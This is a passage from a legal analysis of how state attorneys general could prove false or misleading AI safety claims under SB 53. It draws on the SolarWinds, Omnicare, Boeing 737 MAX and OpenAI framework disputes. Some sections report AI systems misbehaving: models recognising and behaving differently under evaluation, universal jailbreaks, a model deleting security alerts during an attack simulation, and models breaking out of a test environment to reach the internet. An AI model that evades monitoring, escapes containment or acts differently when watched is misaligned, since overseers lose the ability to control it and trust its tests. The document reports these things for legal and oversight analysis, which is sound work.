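| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | These protect the integrity of financial transactions, not source code or networks |
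| Procedures for passing incidents up to management | Dismissed | Two misclassified incidents did not amount to "systemic deficiencies" |

The surviving claim concerned the most concrete promises, which SolarWinds had written for customers. The judge held that they were also part of the information available to investors because anyone could read the page.

The SEC had no rule requiring SolarWinds to do what its Security Statement described, so it tried to use an accounting rule to punish the weak security itself. An attorney general enforcing the frontier laws would not have to stretch the law this way, because those laws already require developers to follow their own frameworks.

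The judge's objection to hindsight would also apply to AI developers. A developer that reports an incident while still investigating it will get some latitude for what it has not yet found out. And if a model later causes a disaster, that alone will not prove the developer's earlier safety claims were false when it made them.

### Why the surviving claim weakened

Both sides then exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. In a joint statement of undisputed facts, the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had implemented practices from the Security Statement, including access based on employees' roles and rules for complex passwords. In April 2025, SolarWinds asked the judge to rule without a trial, arguing that this concession defeated the SEC's "fundamental claim that SolarWinds routinely failed to do so" (quoted in MLex, *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack*,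 2025).

The SEC still had the staff's own words, some of which SolarWinds dismissed as exaggeration. According to MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025), the SEC replied in June that when a defendant dismisses its own incriminating words as "hyperbole", a jury should decide whether to believe that explanation. This is a fair argument for holding a trial, but the SEC would have been in a weak position to win it.

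Much of the dispute was about the word "routinely". A company that writes "we enforce complex passwords" is describing a general practice, and one weak password is an exception to it. To prove the claim false, the SEC had to show that the exceptions were common. Similarly, if an AI developer writes "We evaluate our models for biological risk before release", one missed test might not make the claim false, but "We completed all six biological evaluations on this model before release" is false if the team completed only five.

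The case also shows the limits of internal messages as evidence. In an interview with Todd (2025), *Litigators of the (Past) Week*, SolarWinds' lawyer Serrin Turner accused the SEC of treating staff discussions of risk "as if they were admissions of fraud". Turner was not neutral, but looking for faults is the job of security staff, as it is of safety teams at AI companies. A tester's message that a new model is "terrifying" proves little about whether any published statement is false. Meng Chen's complaint at Ethicon was much stronger evidence because she objected to a particular word, "transitory", that the company kept printing.

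Turner's colleague Sean Berkowitz described questioning a former SolarWinds marketing employee who had publicly said that he warned the company about its security. After Berkowitz showed him documents that contradicted his account, the man agreed that he had lacked the information to support his allegations. An attorney general who relies on an AI company's employee therefore needs someone who saw the test logs or attended the meeting. SB 53 protects most such employees from retaliation.

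Turner added that some companies now wonder whether lawyers should supervise what security staff write to each other. He advised some supervision but warned against overdoing it. If AI developers followed this advice, an attorney general would find fewer candid messages, and the frontier laws require developers to keep few other records of their tests.

### What the withdrawal shows

The parties told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot sue again over the same conduct. SolarWinds paid nothing and gave up only its own possible claims against the government. In the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the SEC explained the decision only as an "exercise of its discretion" and added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on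 any other case.

A statement to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called the outcome a "welcome vindication". Tannenbaum and colleagues link it to the new administration's move away from cases about finer points of disclosure, but also note that the evidence was more favorable to SolarWinds than the SEC had alleged. Both explanations are probably right, but no public information shows how much each contributed.

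No court decided whether the Security Statement was true. The 2024 ruling is one trial judge's view of the SEC's allegations, and other judges may follow or ignore it. But it supports the argument that a company can be liable for specific false claims on a web page it wrote for customers.

A state would not face some of the SEC's difficulties. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* says the SEC would have had to prove that the defendants deceived investors, at least negligently, through a document that SolarWinds published for customers nearly a year before it had any public investors. The firm adds that Brown did not draft the document, although the SEC had alleged that he was responsible for it. The frontier laws do not require proof that an investor was deceived or that an individual was at fault. But an attorney general would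 have the same problem as the SEC in proving what the company's engineers did.

### When an opinion is misleading

A developer might write that its model "does not significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon". Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean letting amateurs try. The developer infers it from question sets, simulated tasks and experts' impressions, so the claim is an opinion about uncertain measurements, though it is worded as a fact.

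The leading American case on misleading opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts with drug makers and others were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that bought shares argued that the statement was untrue. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

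It left three ways to attack an opinion. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) sets out two: the speaker did not sincerely hold the opinion, or left out important facts about the inquiry or knowledge behind it that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb adds the third, in which the opinion contains a supporting fact that is untrue. An AI developer's claim could fail in each of these ways:

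- It announces that a model is below its danger threshold after its safety team has concluded the opposite.
- It writes "we believe the model is below the threshold because outside biologists tested it", and no outside biologist did.
- It writes "we believe the model is below the threshold" but has tested only an early version that was much less capable than the one it released.

The third example is the most useful to an attorney general because the company may have been sincere. Readers naturally assume that the developer tested the model it released.

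The Court also said that companies need not disclose every internal doubt. In its example, a firm need not disclose that one junior lawyer questioned a practice if six senior colleagues approved it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a lone dissenter on its safety team, but the argument would be weaker if the dissenter was the team's only virologist.

A federal appeals court went further in favour of companies in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). The drug maker Sanofi had expressed confidence about a treatment without telling investors that federal regulators had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The court found no deception, partly because sophisticated investors know that regulators and drug companies argue about trial design. Business customers with technical staff might have similar knowledge of AI evaluations, but members of the public would not.

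In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court interpreted a securities statute, and courts need not apply its reasoning to the frontier laws. They may well borrow from it, since those laws also punish misleading statements and their good-faith exception similarly protects an honest opinion with a reasonable basis. The burden of proof could differ, however. Omnicare's investors had to identify the missing facts, whereas under the frontier laws a court may expect the developer to show that it had good grounds for its opinion.

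### Four kinds of safety claim

What an attorney general has to prove depends on the kind of claim the developer made.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it false or misleading | Records the attorney general would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | "We ran all six biological tests, and the safety board reviewed the results" | Nobody ran a test, or the board never met | Logs of test runs with dates and model versions, sign-offs, board papers and minutes, contracts with outside testers |
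| Measurement | "The model scored 38 percent" | The score was different, or the company left out a higher one | Every run, including discarded ones, the model's answers, grading software, prompts and tools |
| Threshold judgment | "The model is below our 'high' capability level" | The company did not believe it, or misdescribed the basis for it | Drafts of the risk assessment, the decision memo, dissents, outside evaluators' reports |
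| Safeguard | "Our monitoring would catch attempts to misuse the model" | The monitoring did not cover some users, or the company knew a way around it | Settings showing which traffic the company monitors, results of attempts to defeat the safeguard, alerts and how staff handled them |

Experts have the least to dispute when a claim is about process. They may still disagree on whether a shortened test was the promised test, or whether results from an earlier version of the model count for the released one. SolarWinds raised a similar question when it disputed what counts as following the NIST framework, according to The Stack, a technology news site. A well-drafted protocol would settle most such disagreements. It can still be hard to prove that a test was never run, because a missing log might only mean that nobody saved the record. The attorney general would want to show that the company's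 systems normally record every run automatically, and then call the engineer who would have run the test to testify.

### How far can a court trust an evaluation?

If a developer states that its model scored 38 percent on a test, the state can check the score against the stored answers or have its own expert grade them again. The expert might also rerun the test on the same version of the model, although the score will vary somewhat between runs. The dispute is harder if the state argues that 38 percent understated what the model could do. The developer's expert would then defend the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts the model had, while the state's expert would say that a determined attacker would have got better results from the model.

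The state's expert can draw on plenty of research. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. This recognition matters because it can change how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly for this reason.

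These findings weaken tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do. A model might deliberately underperform on a chemistry problem that it identifies as a possible test, but most low capability scores have more ordinary causes, such as poor prompting. The findings' effect on the case also depends on what the developer disclosed. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model raised the possibility that it was being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated audits, so readers can discount the results accordingly. A developer that saw the same pattern and published only the reassuring results would be open to the half-truth argument that succeeded against Ethicon.

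Models also outgrow tests of ability. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person about 14.5 hours. That was the central estimate, and the range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks. If a framework set a threshold at 40 hours, nobody could prove from this result whether the model was above or below it. A developer that reported "14.5 hours" without the range would have given the right number but misled its readers.

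### Judgments about thresholds

The same uncertainty makes threshold judgments very hard to disprove directly. In 2025 Anthropic asked small groups of people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only internet access averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63 percent. One expert could call that significant help, while another could object that the groups were small and that writing a plan is different from doing laboratory work. Anthropic chose the cautious reading and added safeguards. If it had instead concluded that the model was just below its threshold, a court would have had no accepted method for finding that conclusion wrong.

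When two credible experts disagree, the burden of proof favours the developer, because the state usually has to show in a civil case that its account is more likely than not, and the disagreement can leave a judge unable to decide. The attorney general would do better to ignore the experts and look at how the company reached its decision. A memo that recommended the higher level, and was rewritten after a manager mentioned the launch date, would be evidence that the company did not believe the opinion it published. An outside evaluator's contrary report would matter too, especially if the company had cited that evaluator in support.

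### Safeguards that might fail

A claim that monitoring "would catch" misuse is partly a prediction, and there is good evidence against strong versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat safeguards across many harmful requests) in every system it had tested. Finding them took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. It would therefore be reckless to publish the claim "Nobody can bypass our safeguards", but "our safeguards make misuse much harder" could be true of the same system.

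A developer's expert would say that no safeguard is perfect and that readers know it. The state's expert would cite the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the monitor let through in the company's own trials. Neither expert can settle how many misses are compatible with the words "would catch" unless the company published a figure.

The SEC's case suggests separating whether a control exists from whether it is good enough. Once the agency accepted that SolarWinds had access controls, it could argue only about how well they worked. For AI safety controls, it is much easier to establish whether the control exists. If a company claims to monitor all use of its model but has switched monitoring off for its largest customers, the settings prove the claim false. The settings would also disprove the claim if they sent alerts to a team the company has disbanded.

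### Which claims are worth bringing

The SEC spent two years investigating SolarWinds and almost two more in court, by Berkowitz's account, and ended with nothing. Given SB 53's small penalties, a state attorney general will not want to repeat that over a disputed reading of a virology test. The most practical cases are those over process claims, followed by those over scores that differ from the company's own records and safeguards that were not running. The attorney general should bring a case over a threshold judgment only with evidence that the company privately believed something else or misdescribed how it reached its conclusion. A case arguing that a working safeguard was not good enough is the least promising.

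This still leaves room for lawsuits, because developers usually support their judgments with facts. A system card that places a model below a threshold will normally mention the tests, the version tested, the outside reviewers and the internal approval. The state can sue if what the card says about any of these is false.

Developers could respond by publishing fewer facts and more opinions. Adding "we believe" would not help much under *Omnicare* if the developer had no proper basis for the belief. The required transparency report also limits this tactic, because a developer can be vague there about what its results mean, but describing what it did requires factual claims that a test log can contradict.

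## Misleading a regulator: Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing was prosecuted over statements it made in emails and briefings to a few officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, whereas Ethicon's brochures and SolarWinds' Security Statement were available to customers. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 US prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, not with causing the deaths or building an unsafe aircraft. The case matters for the frontier laws because they also require developers to send state agencies documents that the public never sees.

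### What Boeing told the FAA

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose pitch up in sharp, high-speed turns. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing admitted in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice that the software originally worked only in those turns, which a normal passenger flight would not include.

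Two FAA groups had to assess the aircraft. One decided whether it was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 needed. Boeing wanted the Aircraft Evaluation Group to require no more than "Level B" training, which took a few hours on a computer or tablet. Training in a full-flight simulator would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines.

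In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn. It then extended the software to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds of take-off and landing. Boeing told the airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

That November the chief technical pilot, whose team dealt with the training group, saw MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told the two of them. A week later the chief pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January. Boeing admitted that both men knew by then that this description was no longer true, although a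 jury later acquitted the chief pilot of fraud. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out and confirmed Level B, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

The training group learned what MCAS could do only after the first crash, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed five months later, and MCAS had activated on both flights.

### Why prosecutors charged deceit

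The victims' families wanted more serious charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Consolidated Response in Support of the Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) explains why prosecutors had not brought them.

| Charge | What prosecutors would have had to prove | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | Boeing's crime caused the deaths, in a place under special US jurisdiction | Not available, because the aircraft crashed abroad, and the evidence was too weak anyway |
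| Fraud involving aircraft parts, resulting in death | The fraud concerned an aircraft "part" and led to the deaths | Not viable, because a judge had ruled that MCAS was not a "part" |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Employees agreed to obstruct an agency by dishonest means, intending to defraud it, and at least one of them acted on the agreement | Provable from the employees' messages and Boeing's admissions |

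Prosecutors could prove the conspiracy charge without showing that anyone had died or that the aircraft was dangerous. To prove that the deceit caused the crashes, they would have had to show what training the FAA would have required if it had been accurately informed, and that this training would have prevented the crashes.

Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas ruled in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the victims' relatives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He reasoned that the pilots would have had adequate training if Boeing had not deceived the regulator. Prosecutors did not dispute the ruling, but said they could not prove the link between the deceit and the harm to a jury. The judge had only needed to find that link more likely than not, and much of the expert evidence was hearsay that a criminal trial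 would have excluded.

Prosecutors said that a trial of Boeing would not have covered the causes of the crashes. They said it would not have covered senior management either, because they had no proof that anyone beyond the two pilots joined the conspiracy. The chief pilot wrote in 2016 that the programme's directives were to avoid creating differences from the older 737, but the admitted facts do not show who set that goal or what pressure it put on staff. They also do not explain why nobody told his team about the change to MCAS, or why Boeing let the software act on readings from a single sensor. Accident investigators and a congressional committee examined the design, but no criminal court did.

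The choice of charge also limited the penalty. The maximum fine was twice Boeing's gain from the fraud. Prosecutors put that gain at $243.6 million, the amount Boeing saved on simulator training. In a November 2024 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the U.S. Department of Justice explained that the losses of the families and the airlines did not legally count towards the maximum.

Prosecutors tried only one person, the chief pilot. They charged him in October 2021 with two counts of aircraft-parts fraud and four of wire fraud. O'Connor dismissed the parts counts before trial, and the jury acquitted the pilot of wire fraud. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's wider failures. A case that relies on a few messages encourages that defence, because jurors hear a lot about one employee and little about the company that set his goals.

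### Three settlements

Prosecutors and Boeing agreed three different ways to end the company's case.

| | January 2021 | July 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Deferred prosecution, with the charge dropped after three years if Boeing complied | Guilty plea to the same charge | Promise not to prosecute, with the charge dropped |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $487.2 million, less the amount already paid | $487.2 million, less the amount already paid |
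| For victims' families | $500 million | An amount for the judge to decide | A further $444.5 million |
| Outside oversight | None beyond regular reports to prosecutors | Independent monitor for three years | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Result | Boeing broke the agreement | The judge rejected it | The judge reluctantly dismissed the charge |

Boeing's 2021 settlement totaled $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth was a criminal penalty, while $1.77 billion compensated airlines for the grounding of their aircraft. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because the misconduct was not widespread and other Boeing staff had told the FAA's airworthiness group about the change to MCAS.

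The families had no say in that agreement. In February 2020 the department had told one of their representatives that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The department later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The families' lawyer wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that this exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations. In May 2024, prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement.

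Prosecutors gave their reasons in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing's own assessments had warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft, but executives prioritised moving aircraft through the factory. This was a safety failing, but the 2021 agreement required an anti-fraud programme, so prosecutors had to describe the failing as weak protection against false build records and false certificates of airworthiness. The original choice of charge still limited what they could act on three years later.

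The families asked O'Connor to reject the 2024 plea. They argued that the conspiracy was longer and broader and involved senior executives, and that the fine should be in the tens of billions of dollars. Prosecutors replied that they had reviewed more than 15 million documents and contacted over 120 witnesses without finding evidence that would prove such a conspiracy beyond reasonable doubt. They also warned that a jury might find a smaller gain from the fraud, which could cut the maximum fine to as little as $500,000. O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

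When prosecutors then moved to drop the charge, some families supported them and others objected that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor largely agreed with the objectors. He called the prosecutors' concern about losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Prosecutors pointed to the chief pilot's acquittal, but the judge had the better argument, since the pilot had blamed Boeing, a defense Boeing could hardly use. He still granted the motion to dismiss, since a judge may not deny one merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest.

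The appeals court rejected the families' petitions in March 2026, holding that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was right. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The Justice Department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

Boeing made its clearest admission about a crash in a civil case in August 2026, when it accepted full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian crash (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* (2026)). The jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, a United Nations employee (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026)). Because Boeing no longer disputed its responsibility, the jury presumably had to decide only how much the company owed.

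### Does the false-statement ban cover private reports?

Large frontier developers could similarly mislead the state offices that receive their incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. The federal crime that Boeing admitted would not normally apply, because it protects the federal government, so a state would have to use its own law.

SB 53 forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management, and does not limit this to public statements. The rest of the act supports a broad reading, because the legislature used "publish" for public documents and "transmit" for documents that go to the state, and attached neither word to the ban. A developer could argue that the law is mainly about public transparency, but it also covers confidential summaries, which would be of little use if developers could falsify them.

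The ban is also easier to defend under the First Amendment when the false statement is made to a regulator. The leading opinion in *Alvarez*, which struck down a law against lying about military medals, distinguished that law from laws against lying to government officials.

Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services in April that its unreleased model writes code only inside a sealed test system, where a person approves each action. In May an engineering team lets the model work unattended on the company's main computers. Nobody tells the employee who writes the summaries, and in July she repeats the April description.

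The April summary was true, but the July one is false, even though its author is honest. Boeing's prosecutors would have had no case on these facts, because conspiracy to defraud requires intent. California's attorney general could have one, because the good-faith exception requires a statement to be reasonable, and a company that reported to the state without asking its engineers would struggle to show that.

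If the author learns the truth in August and does nothing, the state initially has a weaker case, because SB 53 forbids making a false statement but does not expressly require a developer to correct one. Boeing's prosecutors, by contrast, treated the pilots' silence as part of the fraud. If she repeats the description in October, neither she nor the company can plausibly claim good faith. California's maximum penalty would then be $2 million for the July and October summaries together.

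Materiality should be easier to prove for a statement to a regulator than for a public statement, because the reader is known to be an official deciding whether the risk needs attention. An attorney general would look for messages like the one in which the chief pilot warned in November 2016 that telling regulators about a change to another flight control would be a "huge threat" to the training decision.

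As in Boeing's case, the court could decide all this without asking whether it was safe to let the model work unattended.

### Who could catch the lie?

Few people could object to a false confidential summary, whereas employees, outside testers and journalists can all read a false system card and object. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and restricts access to them within the Office of Emergency Services. An engineer who knows that the model runs unattended will not normally know what her company told the state, so she could not report that it had lied. She could still report that it had broken its framework, if the framework promised human approval.

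That leaves the office, which receives only a summary of the assessments and has no express power under SB 53 to demand the assessments themselves. It can compare the summary with the developer's earlier summaries, published framework, system cards and incident reports. If an incident report mentioned a model acting on the main computers at night, an attentive official would notice that it contradicted the summary. But the state would need staff with the time and technical knowledge to make these comparisons.

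An agency can be deceived even when some of its staff know the truth. The FAA's airworthiness staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but the group deciding on training did not. The same could happen in California, because SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to pass the summaries it receives on to the attorney general. A developer accused of misleading one official could argue in its defence that it had told another the truth, just as Boeing's disclosure to the airworthiness staff helped it avoid a monitor in 2021.

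Some of what incident reports contain may fall outside the subjects of the false-statement ban. The ban will cover most reports, since reportable events include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It is harder to apply the ban to a false discovery date given to hide a missed 15-day deadline, but the attorney general could penalise the late report itself. If the report described a different, milder event, the state could argue that the developer had never reported the real one.

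Illinois may be better able to detect a false summary once its audits begin in 2028, because the auditor should have access to both the summaries sent to the state and the engineering records they describe, which no state office would routinely see together.

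## Two complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

Unlike Boeing, which misled a few officials in private, OpenAI publishes its framework and system cards, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it reports doing. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, made that comparison twice in 2026, and each time accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore violating SB 53. OpenAI denies both accusations. No court or agency has ruled on either, and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case over them. California did sue OpenAI over its safety practices that year, but under general consumer and nuisance law.

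### The February complaint

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which roughly means that it could remove the bottlenecks that now limit large cyberattacks. OpenAI was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

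OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that each capability rating requires. For a High rating in cybersecurity, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or disabling a monitor.

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards. Its best evidence was OpenAI's own *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In it, OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only by reviewing actions after they happened, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

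OpenAI said in a note in the same system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

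The complaint was about a release, but the disputed clause concerns internal use, so the attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI's staff used the model on a large scale after SB 53 took effect in January. The framework does not define "large-scale". OpenAI described its monitoring as a large-scale system that covered all internal use of Codex, which suggests heavy use but does not prove it. The state would also have to show that OpenAI trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, which probably only the company's records could establish.

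OpenAI would have a weak argument if it objected that it only treated the model as High without concluding that it was, because the company also wrote that it considered the safeguards associated with a High rating "a necessary precaution".

### What the disputed clause requires

The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the Preparedness Framework, in the column of the same table that explains the risks. OpenAI warned there that a model with High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy might get past its sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI argues that the safeguards address that risk, so a model without long-range autonomy does not need them. This is a sensible account of the clause's purpose. The heading "guidelines" on the column listing the safeguards also helps OpenAI a little.

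But the safeguard has only one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. The framework also deals with autonomy in an appendix, which lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. The first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI would hardly ever have a use for that claim.

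The two readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. OpenAI's reading does not require it to add the safeguards in that case. The critics think the framework requires them for any widely used model with a High cybersecurity rating, and that OpenAI can satisfy the requirement by showing that the model cannot act alone. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models complete tasks in a command-line terminal.

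Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account. An April 2025 blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more useful evidence because it was written ten months before the dispute, when its author had no stake in it. He read the framework as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model.

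The critics have the better reading, but it is not so clearly right that a judge would dismiss OpenAI's.

### Who decides what a framework means

Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model. Neither power includes deciding what the framework's words mean. Even if OpenAI had claimed that power, a court would have good reason to ignore the claim, because a company that could decide what its own promises mean would have no real duty to keep them.

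A judge would therefore have to interpret the clause, and SB 53 does not specify how to read a company's framework. One approach, from contract law, is to read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. That fits this case quite well, because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and could have made it clearer. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

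OpenAI could answer that a framework is not a contract, and that the government should not penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Courts take the second argument seriously when a legislature or an agency wrote the rule, but it is less persuasive from a company that wrote the rule itself. The most sensible test is how a reasonable reader would have understood the published text, rather than what OpenAI privately intended, because the public and the state could rely only on the text.

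Companies have strong reasons to narrow a promise after making it, and sometimes they do so even when the text is unambiguous. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If xAI did the same today and a court accepted its explanation, very little of the duty to comply would remain.

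### Is an honest misreading a defence?

The duty to comply has no good-faith exception. If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI would have broken its framework even if everyone at the company had sincerely read the clause differently.

OpenAI's better argument is that it met the clause on either reading. It assessed the model's autonomy and concluded, from substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Under the appendix, lack of autonomy is a sufficient claim, and after-the-fact monitoring is one of the possible safeguards. But the appendix describes the evidence for lack of autonomy as evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously", and OpenAI had no robust evaluations of that kind.

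The system card contains evidence for both sides. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a set that tests planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed it making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that its attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts its attack had set off, and finished the task. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

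The good-faith exception does apply to the false-statement ban, so the same reading of the clause could be a defence to that charge even if it fails against the other. "We are confident in our compliance" is an opinion, and the exception should protect it if OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed that the safeguards were not required, even if a court later decided that they were.

The attorney general might instead rely on the introduction to the system card, where OpenAI wrote that its High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only the introduction would assume that every required safeguard was in place. But OpenAI disclosed the gap and its interpretation later in the same document, which is how the critics found out. A court might still object that the disclosure came near the end of a long document, but that would be a weak basis for a penalty, since OpenAI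 had volunteered the information.

OpenAI's launch announcement is an even weaker basis for a false-statement claim. Fortune (2026) quoted it as describing "our most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date". That phrase compares OpenAI's measures with its own earlier ones, and most of the measures listed were meant to guard against misuse by outsiders.

The note about ambiguity is a more promising target. In it, OpenAI stated as fact that it had only recently noticed the problem and that it had always meant the clause to depend on autonomy. Both claims could be false if its staff had planned for months to build the safeguards and then found that they would not be ready in time. The claims would also be material, because they are the company's whole explanation for not having the safeguards. There is no public evidence that this happened, and without it the duty to comply is the better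 route for the February complaint.

### The September complaint

By September, OpenAI had a new framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 and identifies as its framework under SB 53. The law had required a published framework since January 1, which raises the question of which document filled that role in February. In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether it was legally bound by it. If the company now argued that the Preparedness Framework had never been its SB 53 framework, it would have to point to another one it had published by February or admit that it had failed to publish a required document.

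The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For every category except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing danger.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on September 14 that the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of at least three violations that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards assigned a tier in any of the four categories or had a section on any of them.

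The Midas Project's sharpest criticism was about loss of control. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts then asked again whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards disputed in February. The incident makes the lack of a published loss-of-control assessment harder to dismiss as a technicality, though it does not show that OpenAI broke its framework in February.

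OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It told *Fortune* that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. OpenAI had published ratings under the older Preparedness Framework. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level.

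Some of these ratings come very close to the missing tiers because OpenAI reused much of the old thresholds' wording in the new ones.

| Risk category | Closest published rating | What the missing tier would have added |
|---|---|---|
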